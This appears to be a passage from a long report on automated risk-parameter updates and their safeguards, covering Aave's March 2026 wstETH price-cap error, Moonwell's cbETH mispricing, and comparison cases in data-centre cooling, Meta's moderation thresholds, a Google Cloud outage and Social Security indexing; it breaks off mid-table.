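On 10 March 2026, an automatic update at Aave undervalued one kind of collateral by about 2.85%. Within two minutes, outsiders had liquidated loans that were healthy at the correct price. A limit on how far a setting could move helped cause the error. A month earlier, another lender, Moonwell, had started using a far less accurate price and could not correct it without a vote and a timelock. Nobody has shown that either case involved a learned policy.

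### How the price cap works

The collateral at Aave was wstETH, a staking token that holders can exchange for a slowly growing amount of staked ether. Chaos Labs puts the growth at 0.06 to 0.08% a week. Aave multiplies this exchange rate by the price of ether, so anyone who could push the reported rate up could borrow more than the collateral was worth. To prevent that, BGD Labs designed a cap on the rate:

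cap = reference rate × (1 + g × years since the reference date)

The reference rate is the true rate on some past date, and g is the fastest yearly growth that Aave accepts. Aave uses the lower of the true rate and the cap. Normally the cap is slightly above the true rate, so it has no effect.

Aave sets g higher than real growth, so the cap rises further above the true rate if nobody renews the reference. In April 2026, LlamaRisk (2026) found that the wstETH reference on Aave's Polygon market still dated from February 2024. The cap had climbed to 1.404 while the true rate was 1.233, so an attacker could have inflated the rate by almost 14% before the cap stopped it.

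In July 2025, token holders approved Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, which let a Chaos Labs program automatically replace the reference about once a month with the true rate from one or two weeks before. This step needs no learning, since the program only looks up an old exchange rate. The proposal also describes a statistical formula for g. As with the slope2 oracle, outsiders could not check the code.

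### The update of 10 March

The vote authorising the program took effect on the morning of 10 March. The program's first update followed about two hours later, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026). The reference for wstETH on Ethereum Core and Ethereum Prime was 1.1572, and the program calculated a new one of 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier. But the reference could rise by only 3% every three days, so it rose to 1.1919 (1.1572 × 1.03). The date attached to the reference had no such limit and moved all the way to 3 March.

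| | Intended | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference date | 3 March | 3 March |
| Resulting cap | about 1.230 | 1.1939 |

The true rate was 1.2288, according to Rekt's *Aave*. The intended cap would have been just above it. The actual cap allowed one week of growth from a rate that wstETH had passed early in 2025, so it was below the true rate and replaced it.

Reaching 1.2282 in steps of 3% takes three updates (1.1919, 1.2277 and 1.2282) and at least six days. If nobody had intervened, the price would have stayed too low for three days, until the second update lifted the cap above the true rate.

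The affected borrowers were using E-Mode, a borrowing mode for assets whose prices move together. It allows high leverage, and many loans in it have a health factor just above 1. The borrowers had pledged wstETH and borrowed ether, so they had little reason to expect a sudden fall in one against the other. The update lowered a loan's health factor from 1.02 to 0.99. LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations between 11:46 and 11:48 UTC, and all of those borrowers had health factors above 1 immediately before the update.

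LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes and alerted the other firms. Chaos Labs had paused its updates by 13:13 and identified the cause by 14:11. At 15:54, BGD Labs and Chaos Labs corrected the price through the manual risk steward. The price had been wrong for 4 hours and 8 minutes, but nearly all of that time came after the last liquidation, so even a response within five minutes would have been too late.

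The correction from 1.1919 to 1.2282 was a 3.05% increase. The manual steward could make it in one step because its limit for this kind of setting was 5%, according to *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*. The automatic program would have had to wait until 13 March, and even then its 3% limit would have left the setting just short of 1.2282.

### Losses and compensation

Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. At the false price, a liquidator who repaid 100 ether of debt received 84.6 wstETH, including the 1% bonus. These tokens were actually worth almost 104 ether. About three quarters of the profit came from the false price and the rest from the bonus.

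LlamaRisk estimates that the borrowers lost a total of $1.03 million. The loss was about 512 ether, according to TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026). Liquidators kept about 499 ether, and Aave collected the other 13 as its usual fee.

Aave recovered the largest sum from a payment made in an auction among Ethereum traders. A trader who saw the update before it took effect had paid to place a liquidation immediately after it. By default, the auction sent 90% of that payment to the address that had sent the update, which belonged to a service run on Chainlink's network. Chainlink Labs agreed to hand over the money, about 141.6 ether. BGD Labs then persuaded one of the traders to return another 41.6 ether.

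TokenLogic proposed refunding 513.19 ether in total, including a goodwill allowance of 1 ether. After the recoveries and Aave's own fee, the treasury's share was 316.94 ether, or about 62%. The loss was easier to calculate than in the earlier example of ether pledged for a dollar loan, where it depended on which day's price the lender used. Here both sides of the loan followed ether's price, so a refund in ether restored most of what the borrower had lost regardless of later price changes, though it didn't reopen her loan.

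Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the program, but TokenLogic's breakdown includes no contribution from it. A forum participant supported the refund but objected that service providers have no financial reason to test carefully if the treasury always pays for their mistakes. This objection is sound, because guaranteed compensation protects borrowers whoever pays for it, but encourages prevention only if the party that could have prevented the error pays at least part of it.

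The emergency measures also took longer to undo than to impose. During the incident, stewards cut the caps on borrowing wstETH from 180,000 tokens on Core and 70,000 on Prime to 1 token each, so that nobody could borrow it at the false price. The manual steward could only double a cap every three days, so restoring the Core cap would have taken 18 steps. ACI's *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* therefore asked token holders to restore both caps by vote.

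### What caused the error

Chaos Labs said the program's design was sound and blamed the contracts, which limited changes to the reference but not to its date. In a later reply, it described a gap between the program and the contracts that appeared only because the reference was more than a year old. The reference had to rise 6.1%, from 1.1572 to 1.2282, whereas a regular renewal would have required a rise of well under 1%.

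LlamaRisk answered that the 3% limit was a fixed, known property of the contract, and that the program was supposed to produce values within it. It added that the failure was reproducible, so simulating the update before release would have revealed it. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) similarly interprets Chaos Labs' own account as describing an off-chain failure to account for an existing constraint.

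The evidence supports LlamaRisk on this point. Chaos Labs is right that regular renewals would never have reached the limit, but a program's first renewal always starts from the existing reference, however old it is. This program was built because references were old, so a large gap was normal at the start. Chaos Labs' own proposal had also suggested a limit of 5% every 14 days on the reference.

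However, the contracts were partly at fault, because the system applied one half of an update in full and the other half only in part. If it had rejected the whole update, the old cap would have stayed in force. That cap was too loose, but it would not have caused any liquidations.

A stricter limit would have increased the harm. The price would have fallen by about 1% with the proposal's 5% limit, but by about 4.7% with a 1% limit. This is because the limit applied to one of the numbers that determine the price, not to the price itself.

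Neither firm was neutral, since Chaos Labs was defending its product and LlamaRisk was asking for the power to co-sign changes. LlamaRisk later took over Chaos Labs' work under a larger contract.

### Which safeguards would have worked

A simulation of the exact update would have caught the error. LlamaRisk proposed running each update on a copy of the live blockchain and checking whether the cap falls below the true rate. Protos reports that a blockchain security professional asked why Aave didn't already do this. Chaos Labs did have a simulation engine and a large set of tests, but these didn't cover such an old reference. Testing typical cases therefore doesn't replace testing the exact update with the current settings. The simulation must also check the resulting price, because the faulty transaction ran without any error.

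The contract could run the same comparison itself as a consistency check. According to LlamaRisk's April description, it already required the new reference to be no higher than the true rate, and the new date to be later than the old one and at most 180 days in the past. The faulty update satisfied these conditions, which guard against a cap that is too high, and the contract had no check for a cap that is too low.

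Chaos Labs promised to use its own program to check future updates before sending them. It objected to a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an unusual fall, because the cap must sometimes be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated rate. The objection is reasonable for a permanent circuit breaker, but it doesn't apply to a check made only when the settings change. If an attacker had inflated the rate at that moment, the check would block the update and leave the old cap in place. Putting the check in the contract would also protect users against mistakes in Chaos Labs' program.

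Chaos Labs also planned to update the reference and its date together. When the limit holds the reference back, the program would choose an older date so that the formula still gives the intended cap. In March, the reference of 1.1919 needed about 0.038 of growth to reach a cap of 1.230, which would take about 19 weeks at the rate then in force. A date that old would have been within the 180-day rule, so one joint update could have set the right cap. This fixes the known fault but doesn't protect against links between settings that the designers have overlooked.

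To address such unknown links, LlamaRisk proposes that reviewers ask, before giving a program control, what would happen if it sent the most harmful values its limits allow. For the wstETH cap, one such update would have left the reference at 1.1572 and changed only the date. The cap would then have been about 1.159, and the price would have fallen by 5.7%, twice as much as it did. This analysis does not require access to the private code, and LlamaRisk notes that outsiders can do much of it from the public contracts. LlamaRisk or any other adviser could therefore have found the flaw before the vote.

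A second signer would probably have missed the error without help, because she would have seen a reference that rose by exactly the permitted 3% and a date one week old, neither of which looks wrong. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study were also worst at spotting broken rules. If the request had also shown the resulting price next to the current one, she would have had a good chance of catching the error, but a computer could then have compared the two prices for her.

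A timelock would have given people time to run these tests. *Manual Risk Agents*, which Aave had discussed before Chaos Labs left, would have delayed the manual steward's changes by one day, during which LlamaRisk or an emergency group could cancel them. It suggested extending the arrangement to automatic changes later. Delaying this update by a day would have done almost no harm, since the reference was already more than a year out of date.

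But the same wait would have applied to the correction. The proposal allowed emergency cuts to deposit and loan caps without a timelock, but made no such exception for correcting a price. Under those rules, the false price of wstETH would have lasted at least a day instead of four hours.

### Moonwell's five-day wait

A similar wait had already caused losses at Moonwell. In February 2026, Moonwell activated a new price configuration for cbETH, Coinbase's staking token. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200, but the configuration didn't multiply by the price of ether, so Moonwell valued the token at about $1.12. Token holders had approved the change (CoinDesk, 2026).

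Liquidators could then seize one cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt. They seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the correct price. Other users pledged a little collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt.

The firm Anthias Labs noticed within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing cap to 0.01, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*. This stopped new borrowing, but the liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a timelock. CoinDesk reports a five-day timelock, while Rekt appears to include the vote in the five days.

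| | Aave, March 2026 | Moonwell, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the price | 2.85% too low | more than 99.9% too low |
| Route for the correction | two signers | vote and timelock |
| Time to the correction | about 4 hours | about 5 days or more |
| Bad debt | none | $1.78 million |
| Borrowers' losses | $1.03 million | about $2.68 million |
| Compensation plan | full refund | about 12% at once, the rest over a year |

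The figures for Moonwell's borrowers and their compensation come from the crypto exchange MEXC (2026). It reports that 181 borrowers were affected and that the liquidations took place from 14 to 18 February. The compensation plan relies on future fees for most of the repayment, so the borrowers also bear the risk that Moonwell earns too little to repay them in full.

After the first few minutes, there was no doubt that the price was wrong, so waiting could not produce useful information. Under the act-or-wait threshold described earlier, a 120-hour response time would have justified a temporary stop even if the alarm had probably been false. Moonwell lacked a quick way to stop liquidations of cbETH or return to the previous price configuration.

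A lender could let an emergency group restore the previous configuration without a timelock, while keeping the timelock for new configurations. The group could misuse this power to block a change that voters wanted, but it could only bring back the rules users had been borrowing under before the change. If the previous configuration were the one under attack, restoring it would not be safe, and the group would need the power to pause the market instead.

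The timelock did not prevent the original mistake either. If the faulty configuration went through the same waiting period, nobody used that time to calculate the price it would produce. Moonwell had reason to be careful. Another mispriced asset had left it with almost $3.7 million of bad debt in November 2025, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

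The case attracted attention because of AI's role in it. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) lists the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author of the faulty code. *Web3 Is Going Just Great* says only that an AI tool wrote at least part of it. Either way, the model helped write a configuration once and had no control over the live price. A human made the final decision, so the incident is better evidence about human approval than about learned policies. A rule rejecting any new configuration that changes the price by more than, say, 10% would have blocked the faulty one, regardless of who wrote the code.

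### Chaos Labs leaves and people take over

Chaos Labs announced in early April that it was leaving Aave. *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*, a statement from Aave's side, attributes the break to failed negotiations in which Chaos Labs asked, among other terms, to be the only risk adviser. Aave's representatives preferred to keep two advisers but were willing to support roughly doubling Chaos Labs' budget. LlamaRisk's statement also mentions Chaos Labs' worries about the work of running Aave's current version alongside a new one. Neither statement gives the March incident as the reason.

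The automatic updates therefore ended because the vendor left, not because token holders had judged them unsafe. Chaos Labs planned to hand over to LlamaRisk over 30 days but to stop the main oracles immediately. LlamaRisk confirmed that these oracles had published nothing since 8 April.

Each setting then stayed at its last value until someone changed it by hand. The first manual change raised the deposit cap for a Pendle token, an increase LlamaRisk described as urgently needed. Aave Labs and LlamaRisk now held the two keys to the manual steward, and both had to sign each change. When a forum participant asked what would happen if they disagreed, LlamaRisk explained their separate roles but gave no procedure for breaking a deadlock.

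Manual maintenance can leave the references for the price caps out of date. LlamaRisk's April list contained 21 entries that needed renewal, the oldest of them 810 days old. The worst was for sUSDe, a yield-paying dollar token whose cap on Ethereum was 52% above its true rate. Its liquidation threshold in E-Mode was 94%, so if an attacker had inflated its rate to the cap, $100 of sUSDe would have supported a loan of up to about $143.

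This neglect explains why Aave wanted automatic renewal. Most of it dated from before Chaos Labs left, so it was not a failure of the new arrangement. LlamaRisk proposed renewing the references by a vote, taking each new rate and its matching date from the historical record. For wstETH on Polygon, this meant raising the rate by about 6.5% in one step, more than either steward could have done.

### The rsETH emergency

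The manual arrangement faced a severe test on 18 April, ten days after the oracles stopped. An attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, through a weakly secured bridge between blockchains, according to LeoDex's *Aave deploys four-layer risk framework after $292M April exploit* (2026). The attacker held some of the rsETH as collateral on Aave.

The list of topics on Aave's governance forum shows that the risk stewards announced a cut in ether's slope1 on the same day, and ether's slope2 was later at the 3% emergency value mentioned above. So people could still change rates quickly, but other steps took longer. Aave needed a governance process to change the price of rsETH before it could liquidate the attacker's remaining positions, and it completed this on 6 May, 18 days after the attack (The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026)).

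There is little reason to think Chaos Labs' oracles would have done better. They adjusted caps, rates and some collateral settings, and none was meant to detect that a bridge had been robbed. If utilisation was above the kink, the published slope2 formula would have raised the rate while the stewards were lowering it. This shows that the stewards could depart from a rule when they judged the situation unusual, but not which response was right.

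The emergency revived interest in a narrower kind of automation. *[ARFC] Aave Risk Framework* proposed "freeze guardians", programs that would stop activity in a market before people can respond, and left less urgent changes to the risk stewards. A participant in *[Discussion] Post-rsETH Post-Mortem* asked for a similar mechanism that would pause borrowing whenever a price moved too far from its expected value. Pausing borrowing would not have helped in March, when liquidations caused the harm, so the designers of such a program have to decide which activity each kind of alarm should stop.

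### The plan for new automatic updates

LlamaRisk's new contract, which token holders approved in May 2026, set the order for restoring automation. Pendle tokens came first, and the price caps that had failed in March were sixth of eight (LlamaRisk).

LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* describes the first step, which uses fixed formulas rather than a learned policy. Aave would own the contracts, and the formulas' coefficients would be public, so outsiders could recalculate each value. This would remove the main obstacle in the slope2 dispute.

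The plan also limits the quantity that harms borrowers. Before a Pendle token matures and pays out, Aave values it at

price = 1 − d × years to maturity

where d is a yearly discount rate. Chaos Labs' system allowed d to rise by 1 point at a time. Six months before maturity, that lowered the price by 0.5%, and three months before maturity by 0.25%. LlamaRisk's formula limits the fall in the price itself, and most of its tests used a limit of 0.1%. Increases have no limit, because a higher price cannot expose a borrower to liquidation. The cost falls on depositors, who are exposed for longer if the token's market price drops sharply.

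The design has weaknesses. A single transaction would publish and apply each value, so nobody could inspect an update before it took effect. The existing contract would still check only an update's age, timing and size, and those checks were not enough in March. LlamaRisk's limit on the price fall is part of the formula, so it offers no protection if the program that computes the formula is faulty, although the contract does enforce an absolute ceiling on d. LlamaRisk could also change the coefficients without a vote. The changes would be public, but borrowers might learn of them only when they took effect.

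People were still setting the Pendle tokens' values on 14 August 2026, when a LlamaRisk review recommended raising two liquidation thresholds by 0.1 points each. By early September, LlamaRisk had reported that the new contracts were in place on Ethereum and had suggested bounds for a vote to activate them, but automatic updates had not yet resumed.

### What carries over to learned policies

The March error arose when limits were applied to a program's output, so a learned policy could fail in the same way. A policy trained in a simulation that always applies its proposals in full would have no experience of a contract that accepts one number and trims another. Developers should therefore build the real limits into the simulation, and the live system should report back which values it applied.

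A good record is also weak evidence about a new version. Chaos Labs' long record before March came from other programs, and the program for the price caps had never sent an update. A retrained policy likewise has no record of its own, even if its predecessor ran for years. Its first proposals should be fully simulated, and a person should check the resulting prices. It should start in a small market where the operator can afford to refund everyone.

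Other errors by a learned policy would be harder to catch. At both Aave and Moonwell, a computer could have found the mistake in seconds by comparing the new price with a known market price. No market publishes the correct liquidation threshold or borrowing rate, so a computer could not check a policy's settings for these in the same way.

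## Records from other live systems: cooling, moderation, cloud quotas and pensions

A thermometer shows within minutes whether a new cooling setting was wrong, a check that liquidation thresholds lack. Companies have also let learned policies change live cooling settings and have published the results. The other records in this section come from content moderation, cloud computing and public pensions, where people, routine software or a fixed formula changed the settings. They are useful because many more people depended on those settings, and because somebody then had to undo a mistake.

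### Cooling at Google's data centres

The settings in a cooling system are *setpoints*, target values such as the temperature of the chilled water, which the pumps, chillers and cooling towers operate to meet. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind gave data centre staff software that recommended setpoints. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. Staff had to vet and carry out every recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that this took too much effort, so Google let the software apply its own choices.

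Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks trained on past data predict how each combination of setpoints would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits.

Several fail-safes guard against a bad choice. The software discards any action whose effect it cannot predict with confidence and checks the rest against limits the operators set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before any equipment moves. If the AI still breaks a limit, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and hand-written rules then take over. This is close to the Simplex arrangement, with the industry's usual method as the backup.

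Savings rose from 12% to about 30% in the first nine months, according to Gamble and Gao. Google measured them against its own past performance, so other improvements made in those months may account for part of the gain. It also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the software may instead use predictive control, which forecasts the effect of each action and picks the action with the best forecast. The distinction matters little here because the forecasts came from a trained model, so the mapping from conditions to setpoints was learned either way.

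### Trials in two commercial facilities

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar algorithm at two sites with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

For three months at each site, the policy and Trane's hand-written rules controlled the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. This method gives better evidence than a comparison with earlier periods. The policy used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity, so the average overstates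 the savings in those conditions.

The policy had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their effects, such as water temperature. Software can guarantee the limits on actions by refusing to send a forbidden value. Meeting the limits on effects depended on predictions, and the policy sometimes broke those limits, about as often as Trane's rules did.

The limits were hard to write because facility managers, who could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to the ordinary rules. The team found others that were too strict by noticing that Trane's rules took actions that the policy was not allowed to take. A lender could use the same method by checking its past decisions against the proposed limits and reviewing any limit that would have blocked a decision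 that turned out well.

The trials also confirmed a problem described earlier for lending records, that a fixed rule leaves no evidence about the settings it never tried. Trane's rules had kept many setpoints constant, so networks trained on those records made forecasts that ignored the setpoints. The forecasts looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. Luo and colleagues discovered this by running a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the network predicted that a second chiller would waste energy when the load was low. They discarded Trane's records, which were about ten times as plentiful, and trained only on data from the policy's own operation, in which it tried an uncertain but promising action 5% of the time.

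The policy saved energy by compensating for a sensor error, but this created a risk. The chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 degrees higher than the main one, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The policy learned to set it to 47°F, which delivered water at exactly 45°F. If a technician recalibrated the sensor, the same setpoint would deliver water 2 degrees above the limit until the policy adjusted. The setpoint bounds of 40°F and 52°F would not prevent this.

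The plant accepted the policy's values only after Trane's operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the ordinary rules if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also stop the policy by hand, and then only Trane could turn it on again. Other institutions could likewise allow several ways to stop a policy but require a person to restart it.

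Cooling is a much easier case than a social institution. Engineers know the physics well enough to say in advance what a sound policy should do, they can measure most effects within minutes, and they can cool water again if it gets slightly too warm. Chillers wear out and sensors drift, but these changes aren't strategic. If a lender alternated daily between two interest rate rules, some borrowers would learn to repay just before the expensive days, which would invalidate the comparison. Even for cooling, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

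### An override that depended on a faulty reading

A more recent failure at a Google data centre involved a fixed rule for electrical power rather than a learned policy. On 20 October 2026, a site in the United Kingdom lost its main supply while staff had a second supply line disconnected for repairs. A controller should then have started the diesel generators, but its sensor was on the grid side of the open breaker, where the disconnected line still carried voltage. The controller therefore detected a healthy supply and did not start the generators.

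Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked the command because of the same reading. A standby controller did not help because it ran identical logic. The batteries ran out before staff could connect another supply. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

The site had a backup and an override, but one false measurement disabled both. A lending platform would have the same weakness if its emergency group could pause a market only through a contract that first read the suspect price.

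### Meta's removal thresholds

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a learned *classifier* scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. Software removes posts that score above a threshold. People at the company, rather than a learned policy, choose that threshold.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 posts score above 0.9, and 950 of these break the rule. Another 1,000 posts score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 800 of them break the rule. Between 0.5 and 0.7 there are 1,500 posts, and 900 of them break the rule. Another 1,000 posts that break the rule score below 0.5.

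| Threshold | Posts removed | Removed wrongly | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,700 |
| 0.7 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 3,500 | 850 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 800 more violations and wrongly removes 200 more posts, which is four more violations caught for each extra wrongful removal. Lowering it further, to 0.5, catches only 1.5 more for each extra wrongful removal.

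If the scores are accurate probabilities, the earlier rule for acting on an uncertain alarm gives the best threshold as w/(w + m), where w is the harm of a wrongful removal and m is the harm of a missed violation. A threshold of 0.9 is right if a wrongful removal is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, and 0.7 is right if it is about 2.3 times as harmful. A company that moves from 0.9 to 0.7 is acting as though missed violations had become almost four times as serious relative to wrongful removals.

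After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. Meta called the change temporary, but it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, according to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts.

War can also make the scores less reliable. The Board noted that people share more graphic images during conflicts to document or condemn abuses, which Meta's policies often allow. If half of the posts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 were now legitimate, lowering the threshold as in the example would remove 500 violating posts and 500 legitimate ones.

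The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns a video posted to Instagram in November 2023. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza. Software removed the post, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. No person reviewed either decision. In December, the Board found that the removal had broken Meta's own policies and that human oversight had been insufficient.

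The Board added that the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. The evidence for this is weak, since a post with a high score might have been removed at the old threshold too. The case is stronger evidence against the appeal process, because an appeal that relies on the same classifier will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes at any threshold.

Meta restored the video with a warning screen before the end of November, after the Board selected the case. By then the video had lost the audience it would have had in the days after the strike. Meta also kept the restored post out of recommendations, which the Board criticised.

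Meta reduced one lasting effect of its emergency measures. A removal normally adds a *strike* to the user's account, and repeated strikes can lead to suspension. Meta withheld the strike when software removed a video for matching one that staff had already judged to break the rules. This made wrongful removals less harmful but did not prevent them. The Board welcomed the measure but considered it insufficient.

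In the other case, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta corrected a rule in stages. It had banned videos that showed the moment of a hostage's capture, even when people shared them to condemn the kidnapping. After families began to share such videos to call for the hostages' release, Meta made an exception around 20 October, but only for accounts in its *cross-check* programme, which guarantees selected users extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone else on 16 November, but only for posts made after that date. Meta did not publicly announce the exception until 5 December.

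Meta was short of human reviewers, which is a good reason to start small. But it started with favoured accounts, which gave them more freedom to speak than others for almost four weeks, and the Board objected to this unequal treatment. An institution that introduces a change in stages therefore also has to justify the order, especially when the change removes a restriction.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would raise its thresholds, so that filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes him as calling this a trade-off that would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. In the earlier example, going from 0.7 back to 0.9 would leave 800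 more violations and 200 more legitimate posts online.

The Board had already asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed. Outsiders need these figures to judge whether either threshold change went too far. The Board's binding rulings can overturn decisions about individual posts, but they do not restore the old threshold for everyone else. An expiry date would have offered broader protection in 2023, because the old thresholds could have returned automatically after, say, 30 days unless someone at Meta justified an extension.

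### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing services and sets a *quota* on how much of a service each customer may use. A program called Service Control checks every request against the customer's quota and other policies. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy change crashed the program worldwide. BTW Media calls the change an automated quota update, and there is no evidence in the published accounts that a learned policy made it.

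Google released its new quota-checking code through a *staged rollout*, a common precaution in which engineers apply a change to a small part of a system, check that nothing has broken, and then extend it. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, the release went region by region from 29 May. The faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so the code passed in every region without that part being tested.

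The change of 12 June was of that kind and contained blank fields. Google copied policy data to all regions within seconds rather than in stages. The code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region and crashed again each time it restarted.

| Time after the change | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | engineers start work on the incident |
| 10 minutes | they identify the cause |
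| 25 minutes | the emergency switch is ready |
| 40 minutes | the switch has taken effect everywhere |
| up to 2 hours 40 minutes | the large Iowa region recovers |

The engineers who wrote the code had included the emergency switch, which they called a red button, to turn off the new checks. It ended the outage but did not prevent it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* lists Spotify and some Cloudflare services among those affected. Ventrata reported problems with its customers' orders and payments, and restoring service does not recover sales lost during the outage. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, the fault did not directly affect streaming and infrastructure resources already running.

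Iowa took longer because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before each new attempt, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do so. A lender that reopens a market after a pause could face a similar rush of withdrawals, so a plan for stopping a system should also cover restarting it.

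The outage also took down the site Google uses to tell customers about outages, so the first notice didn't appear for about an hour. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

A staged rollout of the policy data would probably have confined the crash to one region. Engineers noticed it within two minutes, so even a ten-minute wait before the next region would have been long enough to stop the rollout. The drawback is that quotas would briefly differ between regions, and a customer might exceed a worldwide limit. Google later accepted this drawback and promised to roll out such data gradually, whatever the business need for speed. A check for blank fields would have stopped this error sooner, but a staged rollout can also catch errors that nobody has written a check for.

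Google also promised to make the quota check *fail open*, meaning that requests go through if the check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, because an hour of excess use does less harm than a worldwide outage. It would be dangerous for a lender's price check, because anyone could then borrow against falsely priced collateral. The choice of fallback should therefore depend on whether allowing or blocking requests would do more harm when the check breaks.

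On 27 February 2026, a change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the earlier configuration and added capacity. A rollback was a good remedy here because the earlier configuration still worked and customers could resend most failed requests. Google promised to add mandatory validation checks to its rollouts.

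### Social Security's indexing error

Until the 1970s, retirees receiving US Social Security pensions had to wait for Congress to raise their benefits when prices rose. Critics proposed automatic increases to end these delays (the Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* recounts the debate), and Congress adopted them in 1972. A formula written into law, rather than a learned policy, set the increases, and only Congress could change it.

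It was right to raise retirees' pensions in line with prices, but a mistake to apply the same increase to the formula for people still at work. Their wages already tended to rise with prices, so the formula counted inflation twice.

Suppose the formula gives a worker 40% of a monthly wage of $1,000, or $400. Prices and wages then rise by 10%. The formula raises the share to 44% because prices rose, and applies it to a wage of $1,100. The pension is now $484, an increase of 21%. After ten such years, the share is 104%, and the pension is higher than the wage. At 2% inflation, the share would have reached only 49%. The real formula averaged a worker's earnings over many years, which slowed the effect but did not remove it.

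The flaw therefore did a great deal of harm only because conditions turned out differently from what people expected. A legislative history published by the Social Security Administration lists unexpected inflation in 1973, a warning in the 1974 trustees' report, and an expert panel that confirmed a very severe financing problem. *Social Security In The 1970s*, an account by the law firm Greeman Toomey, likewise says that future pensions could have exceeded workers' former salaries if the trend had continued.

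Monitoring thus detected the error within two years, but the correction took until 1977, when a new law reduced benefits for all future retirees. Many of the roughly six million people born between 1917 and 1921 then received less than people with similar careers who were born slightly earlier or later. A graph of benefits by year of birth had a V-shaped dip, which gave the dispute its name, the *notch*.

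A commission later examined their complaint that Congress had singled them out and found no evidence for it, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue*. Their pensions replaced the same share of earnings as those of later retirees, and they got a better return on their taxes than later generations would. By this account, the slightly older retirees were the exception, because they had benefited from the faulty formula.

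The commission's answer is convincing about the purpose of the law, but less convincing to a retiree who compares her pension with that of a neighbour who did the same work and was born a year earlier. To treat the two alike, Congress would have had to cut pensions already being paid or continue the overpayment. Many older retirees had probably decided when to stop work and how much to save based on the higher benefits, and they could not make those choices again.

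A slower correction would have reduced the gap between neighbouring birth years but cost more. If Congress had phased in a 20% benefit cut at 2 points per year of birth, the change would have taken ten birth years, and nine of them would still have been overpaid to some extent. Officials had a better opportunity in 1972, before the law took effect, when they could have calculated pensions as a share of wages at 2%, 5% and 10% inflation. The 10% calculation would have exposed the error.

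### Matching the fail-safe to the setting

These systems differed most in how soon a mistake became visible and in who had the power to correct it.

| | Cooling | Meta's thresholds | Google's quotas | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed the setting | learned policy | people | policy update, not known to be learned | formula in law |
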